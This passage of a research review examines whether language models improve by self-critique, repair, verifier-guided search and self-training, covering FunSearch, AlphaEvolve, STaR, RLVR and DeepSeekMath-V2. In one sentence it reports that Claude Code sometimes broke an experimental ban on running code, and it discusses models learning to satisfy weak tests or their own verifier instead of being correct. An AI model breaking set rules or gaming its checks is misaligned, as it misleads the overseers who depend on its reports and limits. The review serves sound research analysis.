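| The failed program and generic remarks (placebo) | 11 |
| The failed program and facts about failed tests | 26 |

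When a model could see its failed program, the test facts raised the number of solved tasks from 11 with the placebo to 26. But the facts only offset the harm done by seeing the failed program, and fresh attempts did just as well. The advantage over the placebo is also uncertain. It reversed in a second sample of 60 tasks, though by only four tasks.

In this experiment, explaining a failure to these models added almost nothing over letting them make a fresh attempt. The tests decided whether any attempt had succeeded, including the fresh ones, so the result is not evidence against outside verdicts.

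Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found much the same with Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. The smallest model solved 56.6% at the first attempt and 68.8% after retries with test feedback, an apparent gain of 12.2 points, but fresh attempts reached 74.9%. The largest did about equally well with feedback (81.0%) and with fresh attempts (82.0%). Replacing the test output with a simple notice of failure made no detectable difference at any size.

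Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its old program tends to write it again. When the model could see its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts, falling from 13.8 points for the weakest to 1.9 for the strongest. This trend rests on only six model configurations, but it suggests that the harm might disappear in more capable models.

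### The same test with a proof checker

If the quality of the verdict were all that mattered, repair should work best with a proof checker. Li and Li (2026) tested this in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They took difficult mathematics problems that two models had already failed and gave the models four attempts at each. The larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran with extended reasoning switched off.

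| What the model saw | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Lean's error message | 41 | 30 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and an error from another problem | 26 | 16 |
| A failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

For Qwen, the correct error message more than doubled the success rate of repair, while an error from another problem helped much less, so the model was using the message's content. But repair still solved no more problems than fresh attempts for Qwen, and far fewer for DeepSeek-Prover. Adding a failed proof of a different theorem to the prompt did little to lower either model's success rate, so prompt length alone does not explain repair's poor results.

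Running the loop for longer didn't help. Over 64 attempts on 11 problems, repair with error messages succeeded in 44.5% of Qwen's runs, compared with 62.8% for fresh attempts. With so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's gap was much larger, with 24.5% for repair and 75.3% for fresh attempts. Repair also uses more compute, because its prompts include the history of earlier attempts. Qwen's repair prompts averaged about 9,100 tokens, while a fresh prompt had 115.

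Most of Qwen's benefit from error messages came from 50 problems where its failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. With the error message, it solved 25 of these, compared with 8 when it saw only the failed proof. On the other 117 problems, the message raised the number solved only from 10 to 15. A model told that it is using an outdated language has a specific fact to act on, while one told only that a step doesn't follow still has to work out most of the fix.

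### When an explanation helps

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5's success rate at writing code in ABAP, a specialised language for SAP's business software, rose from 19.3% to 77.1% over five rounds of compiler feedback. Part of that gain must come from the extra attempts, but compiler messages can also show the model exactly which rules of an unfamiliar language it has broken.

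*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven larger models with up to four rounds of repair. Their scores rose 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of errors involving an undefined name, where the error message identifies the problem, and only about 45% of cases where the program ran but gave the wrong answer.

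Some of these gains came from fixing the format. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 competition problems at first, partly because of the required input and output format, and solved 8 after repair. Such fixes are useful to a programmer, but they show little about whether a model can find flaws in its reasoning.

Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts on HumanEval. Fresh attempts scored higher for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% to 76.8%). Repair scored higher for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and used less than half as many tokens. Of the other two models, one scored higher with repair and one scored the same with both methods. This supports Verma's suggestion that stronger models lose less by looking back at earlier attempts, although the gap for Llama 3.3 70B is only four problems. The two methods also used different sampling settings, which may have affected the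 result.

A better explanation can help a model more than another attempt. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had 13 open-weight models act as both student and teacher. A student had up to ten attempts at a problem, and after each failure it tried again with no feedback, with its own feedback, or with feedback from another model.

| Share solved within ten attempts | No feedback | Feedback from itself | Feedback from the best teacher |
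|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

In competitive programming, trying again without feedback raised scores by 17.8 points, about half of the 35.1 points that students gained with the best teacher. Feedback from the student itself added only a little more, even though it could draw on test results. The best teachers added 9 to 17 points over unaided retries. These gains are somewhat inflated because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of 13 teachers for each student after seeing the results, but they still show that a teacher's explanations can help much more than a model's own comments on its mistakes.

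Feedback also beat fresh attempts in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), where models wrote plans for systems whose outcomes depend partly on chance, but the size of the advantage varied considerably with the task. On randomly generated grids, feedback from the verifier raised the share of cases covered by a verified plan by about 14 percentage points more than fresh attempts did. On the study's other tasks, fresh attempts produced most of the improvement that feedback did.

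### Agents that run their own tests

Commercial coding agents work on larger programs and decide for themselves what to run. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much running code helps by forbidding agents to do it. Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.5), Codex (using GPT-5.2) and an open-source agent each tried to fix 200 real bugs under five sets of rules, making 3,000 attempts in all. Banning the two commercial agents from running the project's code lowered their success rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

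Claude Code sometimes broke the ban, but blocking the relevant commands gave a similar result. On 100 of the bugs, it fixed 63 with the commands blocked and 67 without restrictions. The samples are too small to rule out a benefit of several percentage points. The commercial agents also completed 54% to 66% of cases in a single edit, so there was often nothing for testing to correct. Between 81% and 100% of these agents' faulty fixes had passed the checks they chose to run, and more rounds of the same checks can't remove errors that those checks miss.

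### Searching for programs with a score

A verifier can be more powerful when it gives a score, because a system can then build on partial success. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied this idea to mathematics. It works as follows:

1. People write an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions, and supply a simple starting program.
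2. The software picks a few high-scoring programs from its archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program based on them.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the software discards it if it crashes or gives an invalid result.
5. The software adds valid programs to the archive with their scores, and returns to step 2.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The search can succeed even if most of the model's proposals are useless, because the evaluator discards failures with little computation and the archive keeps the rare successes. FunSearch maintains several separate populations of programs and periodically replaces the weakest populations to keep the search varied.

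One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found a program that constructs one with 512. Finding such a set is very hard, but a computer can easily check that no three of its points lie on a line.

The archive seems to matter a lot. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) ran a similar search for formulas used in physical simulations. The verifier accepted 55.0% of programs when the model could see full measurements of earlier ones. It accepted 16.7% when the model had no archive, barely more than the 13.3% for random search. Feedback therefore produced more valid programs, but the experiment did not show that the best of them beat what a search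 based on expert knowledge could find.

These searches also avoid some of the anchoring in the repair experiments. A repair prompt usually shows the model its latest failed attempt, while FunSearch shows it the most successful programs so far, so copying part of an earlier attempt is less likely to hurt.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own AI training

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, used versions of Gemini to extend this method from short functions to whole programs. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dates from 1969.

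Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a key piece of the code for training Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini to write its programs, this discovery fed back into the development of its own model.

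The feedback was far too small to compound by itself. Suppose Google put all the computation it saved in training back into AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve's savings grew in proportion to the computation it used. A 1% saving would then raise the next saving from 1% to about 1.01%. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, k would be about 0.01, far below the 1 that a chain reaction needs.

AlphaEvolve might find another 1% saving next year, and another after that, but those discoveries would mostly not depend on the first. If speeding up this particular piece of code by 23% saved 1% of training time, the code accounted for only about 4% to 5% of that time, so even eliminating it entirely would save no more than that.

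This calculation counts only saved computation. A discovery that made Gemini better at inventing algorithms could have a much larger effect, but the reported savings made training more efficient and did not show that the resulting model was better at inventing algorithms. Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said they took months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. Faster AI research as a whole could still have larger effects than this one tool.

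### Wrong programs that pass, and goals without a checker

Most checks are much weaker than Lean. In İşcan's experiment, fresh attempts produced a program that passed the visible tests for 42 tasks, but a program that also passed the hidden tests for only 26 of them. Tests that a model writes for itself can be worse because they may share the mistakes of the code they are meant to check, as Chen and colleagues note.

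Weak tests are least reliable on hard problems, where few of a model's programs are right. Suppose one in 1,000 programs is right, and the tests accept every right program and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 10 right ones and about 100 wrong ones will pass, so about 91% of those that pass are wrong. Generating more programs doesn't lower that proportion, but better tests would. If developers use the same tests as rewards in training, the model may learn to produce these wrong programs more often.

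Many goals have no automatic checker. For example, no test suite can establish that an essay is wise or that a research question is worth years of work. Chen and colleagues divide setting research directions into verifying results and choosing what deserves evaluation, and better verifiers help only with the first.

It is also hard to check whether a system has become better at making improvements. AlphaEvolve could measure the speed of a piece of code by running it, and then try thousands of variations. To test whether a new training method produces a model that is better at making further improvements, a developer has to train the model, have it work on improvements, and compare its results with the old model's. Each test could take months and a lot of computation, so the developer would have far fewer chances to learn from failure.

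## Training experiments that write the loop's results into the weights

Snell and colleagues proposed distilling the loop's better answers into the model's weights, then running the loop again with the new model. This is the most direct way to turn self-critique into lasting improvement.

### Search and training in board games

The method first proved itself in games. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues called it expert iteration and used it to train a program that plays Hex. In the same year, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar method for AlphaGo Zero, and then for AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi. It works as follows:

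1. A neural network takes in a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses those estimates to explore many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the move the search chose, and its forecast is closer to the actual result.
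5. The better network guides the next round of search.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone reached only 3,055. Search was therefore still finding much better moves than the network's first guesses, so the network still had much to gain from training on them.

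This loop has several advantages in Go that it lacks with language models. The rules of Go score every finished game correctly with almost no computation, but most questions people ask a language model have no such scorer. Training on a fixed set of problems soon becomes too easy, but a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A language model also chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, compared with at most 361 moves in Go, so any search covers a much smaller part of what it could write.

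### From answer keys to self-assessment

STaR, or Self-Taught Reasoner, applied the loop to language models in 2022. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and they kept the reasoning that led to a right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and had it try to write reasoning that led there. They then trained the original model on everything they had kept, and repeated the process with the new model.

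GPT-J fine-tuned with STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% when it was fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. STaR needs an answer key and uses it to check only the final answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so bad reasoning will sometimes reach the right one by luck and end up in the training data.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta trained a model without an answer key. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each request and scored them itself, and training then made the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. Over successive versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The model also got slightly better at judging responses, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%.

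Some of this gain may not be real, because the average response more than doubled in length and GPT-4, which judged the contests, tends to rate longer responses higher. Two successive gains are also too few to show whether the process was slowing down. Reviewing later work, Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and does worse where they can't.

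Newer models can do more without an answer key. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-4B trained on answers it had generated and checked itself. It gained 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME, equivalent to three of the 30 problems, and 6.7 on HMMT, another student mathematics competition. The model improved most when it wrote eight candidate answers per question, the largest number tested, and applied the strictest checking. When it wrote only a few candidates, strict checking left too little to train on.

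Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also removed the human-written questions. A small Gemma 4 model from Google is given only topic names and writes questions with reasoning and answers. Training then uses two copies of the model. The teacher receives the question with the generated reasoning and answer, and the student receives only the question. Each update moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

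Without extended thinking, the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 37.5% to 47.7% after self-training. With thinking, the same model had already scored 69.9% before self-training, which raised that figure by only 1.2 points. Much of the larger gain probably came from distillation making the model's quick answers more like the ones it gives after thinking, as intended. In school-level mathematics, self-training improved clearly on what thinking alone achieved, raising accuracy with thinking from 72.7% to 80.9%.

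Sick and colleagues also tested the method on bad data by replacing three-quarters of the generated answers with wrong ones. The trained model still beat the original by 3.3 points, while ordinary training on the same answers left it 4.4 points worse than the original. However, a control in which the teacher saw no reasoning or answers gained 3.1 points. The answers, right or wrong, may therefore have had little effect on how much the method improved the model.

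### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues, whose formula for the generation-verification gap appeared earlier, also measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them. The gap is the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the model rated well.

On factual questions, the gap was close to zero. Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly, depending on their size, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. A model can usually state a fact it has learned, and without that knowledge it has little basis for judging a guess.

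Sudoku should be much better suited to self-improvement, because checking a grid is far easier than filling it in. The puzzles were small, with four rows and four columns, but most models gained nothing:

| Model | Answers correct before filtering | After filtering by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 7.2% |

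Only some of the largest models gained much. A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models were better at checking mathematics than Sudoku because their training data had more examples of people checking mathematics.

Larger models were also better at filtering on GSM8K, relative to their room for improvement. With one judging method, filtering closed about 3% of the gap to a perfect score for a Qwen-1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 15% for one with 72 billion.

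Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. The gap almost disappeared after two or three rounds on GSM8K and after four on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. It shrank about as quickly in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Some of the first round's improvement was superficial, because training also taught two of the models to use the answer format the test required.

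Repeated training also made the models' answers less varied. The share of problems solved at least once in a few attempts rose, but the share solved at least once in many attempts fell. To find out why, Song and colleagues filtered a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with different verifiers. The fall disappeared when the verifier was an answer key but remained when it was a 72-billion-parameter model. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give them and less likely to give correct answers that were already rare.

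These were base models from 2023 and 2024, with no post-training, and their answers were limited to 512 tokens. Newer experiments have found the same early plateau even with a very reliable verifier. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite proofs in Lean, for example to make them shorter. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, after which results levelled off or got worse. The paper attributes this to the model having learned the most common and useful rewrites, which left few new ones for later rounds. But the trained versions beat the original at almost every number of attempts, so they did not show the loss of variety that Song and colleagues saw.

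Generating more training data doesn't remove the plateau either. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding self-generated examples. Beyond a moderate number, the new examples mostly repeated the old ones, and the verifier's mistakes mattered more. The paper suggests stricter filtering and more varied questions.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) further qualifies the finding about facts. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a new fact as true before they could produce it, and when they were trained on something else, they lost the ability to recognise it more slowly than the ability to produce it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with moderately obscure real facts, such as old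 basketball scores. The gap closed on very well-known facts, which the models could both recognise and produce.

A model might therefore be able to filter its guesses about half-learned facts. But most of these tests gave the model a candidate answer to accept or reject. In a self-improvement loop, the model must also produce the right answer at least occasionally, or there is no right answer to select. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model taught that a fact had changed gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A loop that relied on such a model's judgement could bring outdated answers back.

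### Training on unfiltered output

Repeated training on unfiltered model output can end in model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and the text then degenerated. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

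Collapse can happen even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular fact, and a model reproduces this proportion perfectly. A sample of 1,000 of its documents has a 37% chance of not mentioning the fact. A model trained only on that sample can't learn the fact, and neither can its successors. Over many generations, more and more rare facts are lost.

Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage. In Shumailov's experiments, mixing in 10% of the original text greatly reduced the decline. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation trains on all the data so far, including the original human data. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data every time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. Adding to the data instead limits it to

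1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error, which never exceeds about 1.64. They found the same contrast in language models. This shows that a model can avoid getting worse, but it gives no reason to expect it to get better.

Improvement requires selecting which outputs the model trains on. Filtering with an answer key stopped the loss of variety in Song and colleagues' experiment, while the weaker quality filter in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* only slowed the collapse. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that collapse follows from weak checking. Even a perfect filter protects only what it measures, so a filter for correct answers to mathematics problems would not detect whether the model was forgetting history.

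### Self-correction as a trained skill

Training can also improve the loop itself. A user can prompt a model to find its mistakes, but ordinary pretraining gives the model little practice at this. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better attempts more likely, can reward corrections that work.

In *Recursive Introspection* (2024), Qu, Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of attempts. After each attempt, a fixed message told the model that its answer was wrong and asked it to try again. The model wrote several revisions, an answer checker picked the best, and training made similar revisions more likely. Imitating another model's corrections didn't work as well, partly because the other model made different mistakes.

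Llama 3 8B gained 8.2% over five attempts at GSM8K problems and Mistral 7B gained 6.6%, both using only their own revisions. GPT-3.5 gained 4.6% with prompting alone. The final answer was a vote over all attempts, which probably accounts for part of these gains. Qu and colleagues report that the trained loop solved some problems that a much larger number of first attempts failed to solve. They did not expect the training to help when a model lacks the facts it needs, and warned that it could encourage models to make facts up.

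Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this further with SCoRe (2024), which trains a model to correct itself without being told whether its first answer was right. Simply rewarding right answers on both attempts tends to fail, because the model can learn to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe therefore starts by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH:

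| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Harm rate | 30% | 2% |
| Recovery rate | 10% | 15% |

Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. In the two-rate model, this would raise the accuracy that a long loop approaches from about 24% to about 86%, though both figures are only projections from a single revision. The trained model can revise without an answer key, although the training needed one.

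Reasoning models learn to check their work within a single response, although developers reward only the final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how this behaviour arose in DeepSeek's training "without external self-reflection loops". But the models may already have checked their work before reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found long, reflective solutions in samples from models that had not yet had this training. Reinforcement learning probably made the behaviour more common and more useful.

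A routine that hurts a model's performance when the model is only following instructions can become useful after training. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model could consult a textbook while writing proofs. Before training, it scored 51.5% with the book and 55.7% without it. After reinforcement learning, it scored 79.5% with the book, though some of that gain presumably came from practice at writing proofs.

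Training can also keep a loop improving for longer. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model reason about a problem, summarise its work, keep only the summary and continue. They used reinforcement learning to make the model better at building on its summaries. On HMMT, its accuracy rose from 40% with a limit of 16,000 tokens per problem, the same as in training, to nearly 70% with about 500,000. It also improved on science questions, although it had trained only on mathematics.

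This plateau comes much later than those of most prompted loops. In the same study, the original model improved more with summaries than with self-refinement, so the loop's format helped even before training. Training gave the model a lasting ability to use the loop, but the model does not retain what it finds when using it.

### Does training add ability or reliability?

These results leave open whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it has. Researchers usually study this by plotting pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, against k. The value at k = 1 shows how reliable the model is, and the values at large k show how many problems it can solve at all.

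Yue and colleagues plotted these curves for models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell.

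Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model got 25 of these problems right at least once, and for 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

Training can make a model more accurate on its first attempt and yet leave it solving fewer problems over many attempts. Suppose method A solves 80% of problems, method B solves the other 20%, and a model chooses between them at random. It solves 50% of the problems on the first attempt and practically all of them within 64 attempts. Now suppose training leads it to choose method A 99% of the time. It then solves 79% on the first attempt but only about 89% within 64 attempts, because it rarely tries method B.

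*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this result. When different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. A model that learned to recognise which problems need method B could avoid the trade-off, and recognising them would be a new ability.

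Another cause is that training gets little information about hard problems. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time, leaving training with no right answer to reinforce. Learning from easier problems can also make the model's rare successes on hard ones rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses are mainly on such problems, which a model solves unreliably but could get right with repeated attempts. This may be why Yue and colleagues found some narrowing even with a reliable answer key, although such a key had prevented narrowing in Song and colleagues' simpler training.

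In the main reply, NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. They reported that it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle on which the original model failed at every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the original had been weakest, which suggests that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon or used subjects that the models already knew well.

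Longer training also plateaus. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps, the gains shrank and the model stagnated or began to get worse. NVIDIA proposes sampling many more answers to each problem, which should catch more of the rare successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead for reordering the problems so that easier ones prepare the model for those it can't yet solve.

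Feedback on individual steps can also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model produced a target behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The original model would have a 92% chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 500 samples, so by the usual test this was not a new ability, although the paper presents it as one. The result does show that some failures of reinforcement learning come from the reward and not from a limit in the model.

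The broadest recent comparison mostly supports the sceptics. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, just 3.5% still counted after further sampling or a reading of the solutions.

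When the token limit was tight, most of the improvement came from finishing within it. On the problems where training helped most under a 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%. Training had therefore taught the models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the result of a search.

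Yang tested a later version of ProRL and found that its gain in physics came entirely from finishing in time. This doesn't refute the original claim, which was strongest for logic puzzles that Yang did not test. In another negative result, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 right answers out of 30, so the drop may amount to a single problem.

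Training on a stronger model's solutions is one well-established way to raise the whole curve. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat the original at every number of attempts. This method is useful to anyone with access to a better model, but recursive self-improvement would have to work without one.

For the models in these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely, with some evidence of new abilities after long training on unfamiliar tasks. The experiments don't show what much larger training runs at AI companies can do. Making a model more reliable at individual steps can also let it solve longer problems that were previously out of reach. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 1% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 10 billion attempts, so no realistic amount of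 sampling would find the solution. If training raises the success rate on each step to 60%, the model will solve the problem about 8% of the time, and those solutions can be used in the next round of training.

### Updating the weights during use

Most of these methods separate training from use. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, trains a model to update its own weights when it receives new information. Given a passage of text, the model writes notes on its implications, trains on them, and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write better training material for itself.

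Before training on the passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on them and on its own notes raised this to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In a separate test on a few simple visual puzzles, a small Llama model chose how to generate extra examples and which training settings to use. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it learned to make these choices. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. The result therefore measures how well the model learned to choose, and is weak evidence about harder puzzles.

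SEAL comes closer to recursion than STaR because the model gets better at writing its own training material, which is part of the improver. The rest of the improver stays fixed, including the training procedure and the questions with known answers that provide the reward. The process is also slow, because testing each set of notes means training a copy of the model, which took 30 to 45 seconds even at this small scale. The gains didn't accumulate well either, since the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned from new ones.

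## Training experiments that also improve the critic or set new problems

The solver-verifier equations suggest that self-training keeps working longer if the verifier improves along with the solver. Some researchers have therefore trained the critic as well as the model that writes the answers. Others have had models invent their own problems so the training doesn't run out of suitable ones.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

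Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and to find the faults in them. An answer key is of little use for this, because many proofs have no final answer to look up, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0.
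2. A verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. It earned more the closer it came to the mathematicians' score.
3. A verifier can predict the right score while listing faults that don't exist. Mathematicians therefore graded some of its critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to judge whether the faults were real. Its judgement became part of the verifier's reward.
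4. The prover trained with the verifier's score as its reward. It also had to assess its own proof, and it earned more for an honest assessment.
5. As the prover improved, the faults in its proofs became harder to find. The researchers used these new proofs to train a better verifier, and the cycle began again.

Step 3 raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate, although the meta-verifier itself graded the critiques.

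Before the training in step 4, when the prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair the flaws when the verifier pointed them out. This suggests that training a model to write better proofs doesn't automatically make it a better critic, though Shao and colleagues report the behavior as an observation, without an error rate.

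Leaving aside a check on the response's format, the prover's reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives itself, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. If m is 1, a worthless proof earns 0.24 when the prover rates it as worthless and nothing when the prover rates it as perfect. A perfect proof earns the full reward of 1 only if the prover rates it as perfect.

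Labelling became slower as the faults grew subtler, so the researchers automated it. The verifier assessed each new proof many times, and repeated meta-verification checked any fault it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults received the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with none received 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two training iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

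As in the olympiad pipeline, repeated readings can't catch a fault the model always misses, and here the flawed proof would enter the training data as a perfect one.

After training, the prover could assess and revise its own proofs. When the researchers raised the limit from one attempt to eight, average proof scores rose substantially on 31 problems from the olympiad's 2024 shortlist. The scores came from their own verifier, so part of the rise may reflect skill at satisfying that verifier.

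The system used far more computation for the competitions, and human experts marked the results. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the highest human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline also solved five, using only prompts, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show how much the training added.

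### Learning to criticise from reference solutions

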